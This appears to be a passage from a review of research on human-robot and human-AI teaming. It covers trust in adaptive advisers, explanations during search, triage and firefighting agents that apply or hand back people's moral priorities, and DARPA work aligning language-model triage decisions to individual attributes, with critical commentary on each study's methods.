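With a flat start, adapting clearly improved trust and agreement and lowered workload. People also felt less frustrated and thought they were doing better, but their measured performance did not differ significantly between advisers. This measure combined their remaining health and time according to their own stated priorities.

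Adapting brought no clear benefit when the adviser had an informed start. This is probably because the students were similar to one another and to those in the earlier study, so the average already described most of them well and left the adviser little to learn. The students were also less willing to rely on the adapting adviser in future than on the one that never learned. Bhat and Shi suggest that its small adjustments may have made it seem less predictable.

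Bhat and Shi conclude that personal adaptation helps only when no good starting estimate is available, but the people they studied were too similar to support such a broad claim. An average can be accurate for most of a group and badly wrong for someone unusual, such as a paramedic who would take far more risks than the rest of the crew to save a minute. They acknowledge that a good average will be harder to find among more varied people.

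A smaller experiment gives the flat-start result some support. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) gave 12 engineering students the same task and the same three advisers, and the adapting adviser again earned the most trust. The researchers were still collecting data, so the later group of 24 may include these 12 students, and the two results should not count as independent confirmation.

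Trust in the adaptive adviser with a flat starting estimate (0.65) was also lower than trust in any adviser with an informed one (0.71 to 0.73). Different people took part in the two experiments, so the gap may not be due to the starting estimate. Still, it suggests that a search team could gain a lot by collecting choices from crews like its own before the robot works with its first partner.

### Marines who believed they had trained a vehicle

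People may trust a robot more if they think they taught it. In *This Is My Robot*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Yurkovich (2020) tested this idea with 40 infantry Marines and a real tracked vehicle small enough for one person to carry. The thesis describes earlier research by Robert Gutzwiller and John Reeder, in which people chose search plans that a human had helped to train more often than plans trained without one, but trusted them less. Those plans came from other participants, so Yurkovich wanted to see what would happen when people used a robot they had trained themselves.

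The Marines first played a game in which they drove a virtual copy of the vehicle through corridors, rooms and a courtyard. Researchers told one group that the game was teaching the vehicle to behave as they did, and showed them a diagram of a neural network that changed after each exercise. They told the other group that the game was for learning what the vehicle could do. Each Marine then sent the real vehicle to scout a courtyard and building while counting red blocks on a screen, a task that stood in for a squad leader's other duties.

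The training was a deception, as the game recorded nothing and the real vehicle had no autonomy. A hidden operator drove it for both groups. For the Marines who thought they had trained the vehicle, the operator had watched them play and copied four of their choices: how fast to cross the courtyard, whether to inspect a box, whether to peek into a room before entering, and whether to go round the edge or straight to the door. For the other group, the operator drove the same way every time.

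| | Believed they had trained the vehicle | Learned its capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent in the game | 19 min 10 s | 14 min 58 s |
| Asked for autonomous mode over remote control | 12 of 19 | 9 of 21 |
| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.79 | 4.96 |
| Average number of looks at the vehicle's video | 37.2 | 36.6 |

Only the time in the game differed significantly. The Marines took the training seriously, but it did not measurably increase their trust. Bad weather and the training schedule had reduced the sample from a planned 50. Even 50 would have been enough to detect only a fairly large difference, so the training may still have a modest benefit.

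The design may also have hidden a benefit. All the Marines had to use autonomous mode, and those who had asked for remote control were told that the previous participant had dropped the controller, which may have made the vehicle seem less reliable. The Marines who believed they had trained the vehicle never saw what it had "learned" before the live test. Yurkovich suggests that they may have kept checking the video to find out, and recommends showing people a replay of the trained behaviour first. The experiment tested what happens when professionals believe they have taught a robot and it copies a few of their habits, not what happens when a robot has really learned from them.

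### What explanations cost during a search

An operator who sees a robot leave its planned route needs to know why before deciding whether to correct it. The robot could explain every change or wait until someone asks. In *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021) compared these approaches in the computer game Minecraft. Each of the 60 participants, mostly students, watched video from a robot searching a collapsed building and marked victims, blocked passages and new openings on a paper map. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which was a character in the game, and nobody taught it anything.

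Asking for an explanation takes effort because the person has to notice what they don't know, put it into words, send the question, watch for a reply and understand it. If the robot gives its reasons without being asked, the person only has to notice the message and understand it. But a steady stream of messages can distract someone who is trying to follow a video and draw a map.

Chiou and colleagues assigned 15 people to each of four versions of the robot. The first explained every departure from the plan without being asked, and the second explained only when asked. In early trials, most people never asked the second version anything, so the researchers added a third that also explained only when asked, but whose users had practised starting conversations with it. The fourth never gave explanations, but all four reported their location and progress.

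The practice made people ask more questions, but the extra questions were mostly about where the robot was and what it had found. People who practised did not ask "why" more often than those who had an identical robot but no practice, and their maps were no better.

Overall, the four versions did not differ significantly in the number of victims correctly recorded, map accuracy, workload or trust. In a direct comparison, people whose robot always explained made more accurate maps than those who had practised asking. This difference could easily be chance, because there were six possible pairs and no correction for multiple comparisons.

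Chiou and colleagues nevertheless recommend that robots both volunteer information and answer questions, partly because a moderate number of explanations was associated with better results across all the teams. They counted only answers to "why" questions as explanations, so the number also depended on how curious or confused each person was. Following the search well may have led someone both to ask a few good questions and to draw a good map.

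The robot's reasons for changing course were also easy to guess, because the participant could usually see on the video that debris blocked a door or a wall had a new gap. The robot and the participant also had the same goal. Chiou and colleagues suggest that explanations may matter more when the partners' goals could differ, as they can when a robot is still learning an operator's priorities. An operator can't tell from the video whether a drone skipped a gully because of strong wind or because it underrates gullies, and the drone's priorities need correcting only in the second case.

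## Setting moral priorities for triage and firefighting

Triage means deciding who receives which care, and how soon. When two patients need a hospital's last intensive-care bed, for example, the choice depends on the priorities of whoever makes it. An operator can send a drone back to a gully it skipped, but a patient who has waited too long may not recover. Experienced doctors can also disagree about such a choice when they have the same facts, so a machine cannot learn the right answer just by collecting more information.

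In a Dutch experiment described in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) tried to pass health professionals' own values to a software agent. The agent was an on-screen program, not a robot, but a robot medic would need to learn the same values.

### Four questions about who comes first

In the simulation, patients arrive at an emergency unit during a pandemic. Each can go to intensive care, a general ward or home, and patients get worse while they wait for a decision. Beforehand, the professionals answered four questions about age, profession, gender and family situation. For age, they could prioritize patients over 60, patients under 60, or neither group.

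The agent then gave each patient a score, starting with 3 for severe symptoms, 2 for average and 1 for mild. Each stated preference added 0.25 if the patient fit it and subtracted 0.25 if not. A score of 2.5 or more meant intensive care, 1.5 up to 2.5 meant the ward, and anything lower meant home.

Suppose a doctor gives priority to patients under 60, to medical workers and to parents, and has no preference about gender. These two patients are invented:

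| Patient | Symptoms | Preferences | Score | Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired teacher, 70, no children | Severe (3) | −0.75 | 2.25 | Ward |
| Nurse, 40, two children | Average (2) | +0.75 | 2.75 | Intensive care |

The sicker patient gets less care. The doctor may have meant the preferences only as tie-breakers, which is how they would have worked in a strict ranking with symptoms at the top. The formula also has no term for free beds, so the teacher would go to the ward even if intensive care were empty. The doctor would not have learned of either result from the four questions.

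### Three ways to divide the decisions

Seven professionals first triaged 16 patients alone, then worked through new sets with the agent in three team designs:

1. The agent gave advice and the professional made every decision. This advice came from other people's choices, not from the questionnaire.
2. The agent and the professional divided the patients. The agent applied the professional's stated values, but handed over patients with equal scores when only one bed was left. The professional could change who decided about any patient.
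3. The agent applied the stated values to every patient. The professional could only watch, and revise the values for next time.

Five of the seven participants ranked the first design highest, and six ranked the third lowest. The remaining participant liked the third design, but only if a human could overrule the agent. None felt that answering the questionnaire gave them control, although some noticed that the agent was following their answers. One understood the agent's reasoning but did not always agree with its decisions.

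When the patients were divided between each person and their agent, two people left their agent to work because they had seen it apply their values, and this gave them more time for their own patients. Most of the others felt they had to keep watching their agent because it could fill a bed they were about to need.

The agent explained its advice and decisions to the professionals, who mostly had no time to read the explanations. One said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". They most often opened an explanation because the agent had disagreed with them. Afterwards they rated the explanations as useful, and several suggested pictures instead of text.

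Even with the final say, the professionals did not always judge independently. When the agent's advice differed from their own opinion, many changed their decision because they thought the advice represented what doctors generally do. "All those other doctors probably know best," one said. The advice actually came from ten people who were not medical experts.

With seven participants, the results are more like interview findings than measurements. Everyone also saw the designs in the same order, so fatigue or practice could have affected opinions of the last one.

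### A larger test of the same designs

*Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, by Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), repeated the comparison with 21 people who had no medical background. The study took place in February 2021, when people in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would soon run out of beds. Each round had 16 patients, three intensive-care beds and six ward beds, and the three team designs came in random order.

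Even under the new scoring rule, small preferences could decide whether a patient went to intensive care. A patient now needed a score of 3, and severe symptoms gave exactly 3. A severely ill patient of average fitness therefore went to the ward if they had one trait that the participant ranked lower and nothing to offset it.

When the agent decided everything, teams followed the medical guidelines less often and saved fewer patients than when it gave advice or took a share of the patients. Teams led by the agent did not do significantly worse on either measure than people working alone, but those people were untrained and always worked alone first, before they had any practice.

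The agent may have done worse because it scored patients one at a time. Van den Bosch and colleagues describe people looking ahead, for instance by sending a severely ill but fit patient to the ward to save a bed for someone in worse condition, but they could not confirm how often this happened. Looking ahead would not have directly raised the guideline score, because the ambulance nurse who set the correct answers judged each patient without knowing how many beds were free.

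The researchers also checked whether decisions matched the values people had stated. A decision scored +1 if it was consistent with those values, −1 if inconsistent and 0 if unrelated. The averages for the four conditions ranged from −0.22 to 0.12 and overall did not differ significantly from zero.

The measure cannot show that people abandoned their stated values when they faced a real case, because it probably reflected symptoms and bed shortages more than values. Even the agent that decided alone, which had those values programmed into it, scored −0.14. Van den Bosch and colleagues blame the questionnaire, which asked for opinions in the abstract and gave people little reason to think them through.

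When the agent decided everything, these participants reported a lighter moral burden but, unlike the professionals, did not report significantly less control. The researchers doubt that their questions measured control well, since someone can be content with how the beds were shared out without having influenced it.

### A robot that hands over sensitive decisions

The triage agent handed patients over only when their scores were equal and one bed was left. A firefighting robot needs a broader test, because a decision can be morally difficult even when the options aren't tied. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and TNO have worked on one with the Rotterdam fire brigade. In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) proposed that the robot should identify morally sensitive decisions and leave them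 to a person. They asked five experts how to measure whether that person would have meaningful control. This roughly means that the person understands the robot, can influence it in time and takes responsibility for what it does.

They built and tested such a robot in simulation a year later. For *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025), expert firefighters named the features that matter in four kinds of decision:

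- whether to keep searching for victims or switch to fighting the fire
- whether to put out a fire or evacuate an injured person first
- whether to send in firefighters to find the source of the fire
- whether to send in a firefighter to rescue someone critically injured

Another 54 people rated how morally sensitive different versions of these situations were. The researchers fitted a formula to the ratings for each kind of decision. The one for sending in a firefighter to rescue someone is:

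sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × minutes until the building may collapse − 1.91 if the temperature is below the safety limit − 0.48 if the victim is close to the source of the fire

The robot compares the result, on a scale from 0 to 6, with a threshold. In the survey, people stopped being comfortable with a machine deciding at a sensitivity of about 4.2. The researchers made one robot that handed over decisions above 3.5 and another that did so only above 5.0. For a victim far from the source of the fire, the two would behave like this:

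| Situation | Sensitivity | Threshold of 3.5 | Threshold of 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes left, temperature below the limit | 2.56 | Robot decides | Robot decides |
| 40 minutes left, temperature above the limit | 4.47 | Person decides | Robot decides |
| 20 minutes left, temperature above the limit | 5.47 | Person decides | Person decides |

The score is lower when a victim is close to the fire, although a rescue there would seem more dangerous. The formula predicts how the survey participants rated a situation, which is not the same as how much is at stake. The person working with the robot did not help set the formula or the threshold, and could only take decisions away from the robot, or give them back, as they came up.

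Seventy-two people, recruited from the university and the researchers' own contacts, each worked with both robots in a simulated burning office building. Both robots told participants the options, the predicted sensitivity and who would decide. A third of the participants received no further explanation, another third also saw how much each feature had contributed to the sensitivity score, and the rest also saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

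| | Threshold of 3.5 | Threshold of 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions given to the person | 71% | 19% |
| Trust in the robot's morals (0 to 7) | 5.81 | 5.44 |
| Trust in its abilities (0 to 7) | 5.92 | 5.65 |
| Meaningful human control | 51% | 47% |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in trust in the robot's abilities, but the difference in control was small. The control score is the lowest of five measures, such as how well people understood the robot and how responsible they felt. Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed that the robots differed in how much they handed over. Of those, 22 preferred the robot that handed over more and 11 preferred the other. The number of victims rescued did not differ measurably between the robots, since most teams rescued everyone.

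People took over more decisions from the robot when it showed them possible consequences. With the higher threshold, this effect grew as the situations became more sensitive. Showing a list of contributing features had no such effect. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that seeing consequences reminds people of their responsibility for what happens next.

Even so, participants took over only 27% of the decisions with a sensitivity between 4.2 and 5.0 that the second robot kept. On average, people in the survey would have been uncomfortable leaving these decisions to a machine. Whether people made a decision therefore depended much more on the threshold somebody had set before the fire than on their right to overrule the robot.

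The participants were not firefighters, and the consequences were texts and pictures that the researchers had prepared in advance. A robot in a real fire would have to work out the consequences itself. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, also describes TEAMS, a later system for firefighting robots. TEAMS suggests where the robot should go next, explains the suggestion to the operator, and then drives the robot there on its own. This could help in smoke, where steering by camera is difficult. The system brings the work closer to real robots, but its suggestions are about navigation, not whom to rescue.

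### Setting triage software to one person's attributes

In the Moment, a programme run by the US military's research agency, DARPA, studies whether a machine can decide as a particular trusted person would, rather than which decisions it should hand over. The results so far come from software that chooses among written options, not from robots, and the software does not examine or treat anyone.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) presents 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes of the person deciding, including fairness, risk aversion and moral desert (the idea that people who behaved well deserve help first). The researchers prompted a language model to follow a chosen attribute, without training it further.

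*ALIGN* (2025) shows how adding a moral attribute to the prompt can change a model's triage decision. In its example, a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief are both hurt, and the thief's injuries are worse. With no attribute in the prompt, the model treats the thief first because of those injuries. When the prompt asks for high moral desert, the model treats the other person first and cites that person's "moral merit".

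The prompts describe a high and a low version of each attribute. In *DecisionFlow* (2025), which uses the same six attributes, the high version of continuing care directs the model to put continuity of care for current patients first. However, several high versions begin with a military triage setting, while the corresponding low versions begin with a specialised algorithm, so some of the difference in the model's choices could come from the wording rather than the attribute.

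The simplest way to score agreement is to label each answer with the attribute it expresses and count how often the model picks the answer that fits the target. This method treats an attribute as either high or low, but people usually fall in between. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) therefore calls for tests in which every answer has a value on every attribute, so that a model can aim for any trade-off. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes a system that takes a similar approach. A language model scores each option on the attributes, and a separate statistical step makes the recommendation.

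Suppose a medic's score for moral desert is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. If treating the thief scores 0.2 and treating the other person scores 0.9, a program that picks the closest option will treat the thief. If the medic's score were 0.7, the program would treat the other person. A teacher can check these numbers one by one, which is harder to do with a model that reads a description and gives only an answer.

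The latest results use four attributes, which McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, define as follows:

| Attribute | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | How far someone favours patients who were not to blame for the situation |
| Affiliation focus | How far someone favours patients from their own unit |
| Personal safety | How far someone puts their own safety first |
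| Search or stay | How far someone looks for more patients instead of treating the current ones |

Sixty-four military medical staff made decisions in test cases that showed where they stood on these attributes. Most were probably combat medics, since medics made up 52 of the 75 people recruited. The participants then saw decisions by several programs, some set to a profile like their own and others to a different one. The alignment score measured how well each program's decisions agreed with theirs.

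People trusted a program more when it agreed with them more, but the correlation was only 0.22 to 0.23, so agreement accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. When they had to delegate to one of two programs, they chose the one set to match a person's attributes over the standard one 85% of the time. Because they had to choose one, this does not show how often they would let either program decide in their place.

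According to Kitware, which built software for the programme, DARPA now wants people to delegate 85% of decisions to AI, up from 60% in the first phase. The 85% figure from the triage test measures something else, so it does not show that the programme has met this goal. The second phase has moved from triage to cybersecurity.

DARPA (2022) asked from the start for an alignment score that would predict users' trust. But if a medic favours their own unit, software that does the same will score highly, and the medic may trust it more for that reason. The score measures whether the software has learned the user's priorities, and someone else has to judge whether those priorities are good.

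Stating a priority in a prompt may also fail outright. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) gave five language models an organisation's policy and measured whether they weighed the evidence accordingly. In credit decisions, they largely did not. The models were also poor at the task, reaching 44–54% accuracy when a simple linear formula could reach 71.5%, so the result may be weak evidence about triage. It is still a reason to test whether a model follows a stated priority before relying on it.

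### Whether to decide beforehand

A robot searching underground may lose its radio link, and patients may get worse while a machine waits for an answer. People who can control a machine only by approving each decision have no control in these situations. Van den Bosch and colleagues accept that people can keep some control by defining in advance when and how the machine may act. A firefighter could then settle the hard questions with colleagues at the station, when they have time to debate them.

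People's behaviour under pressure supports this view. The health professionals left explanations unread and deferred to advice from strangers, and the participants in the firefighting game did not intervene in most of the sensitive decisions. Someone asked for approval in the middle of an emergency may give it with very little thought.

The objection is that nobody can write down everything that matters. Guidelines may favour younger and fitter patients without covering the choice between an old, fit patient and a young, unfit one. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, a study of 32 physicians, triage criteria varied between doctors. Several said they consider things that are not in any checklist, and one called these not "necessarily quantifiable". For example, a person may look ahead to the next patient without ever having stated that as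 a rule.

People may also reject their own rule once they see the decisions it leads to. The direct evidence for this is thin because the larger study's measure of values did not work. It comes mainly from the professional who understood the agent's reasoning but disagreed with some of its decisions. Still, the retired teacher example above shows how this could easily happen. Few doctors would defend that result just because it followed from their answers.

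Supporters of deciding beforehand can reply that four abstract questions are a poor way to teach values. McVay and colleagues inferred people's attributes from their choices in specific cases, and those attributes predicted whom people treated and evacuated first in a less restricted virtual-reality exercise. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that an agent could simulate the consequences of an instruction and show them to the person who gave it. A doctor who saw the retired teacher go to the ward in a simulation could change the rule before any real patient arrived.

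A rehearsal covers only the cases someone thought to include, and a sensitivity formula misses any danger it has no term for, such as asbestos in a ceiling. The person then needs another reason to check for such a danger, such as a list of consequences that mentions asbestos dust.

The triage teams did best with the agent as an adviser or a partner, which supports keeping a person in the decision when one is available. But a person was at the screen in every triage session and could have made the decisions, so these experiments do not test the situation where deciding beforehand matters most, when no one can be reached. A fairer test would cut the link between person and robot, then compare a robot that had learned its teacher's priorities with one that followed only the standard protocol. The teacher would review both sets of decisions without knowing which robot had made them.
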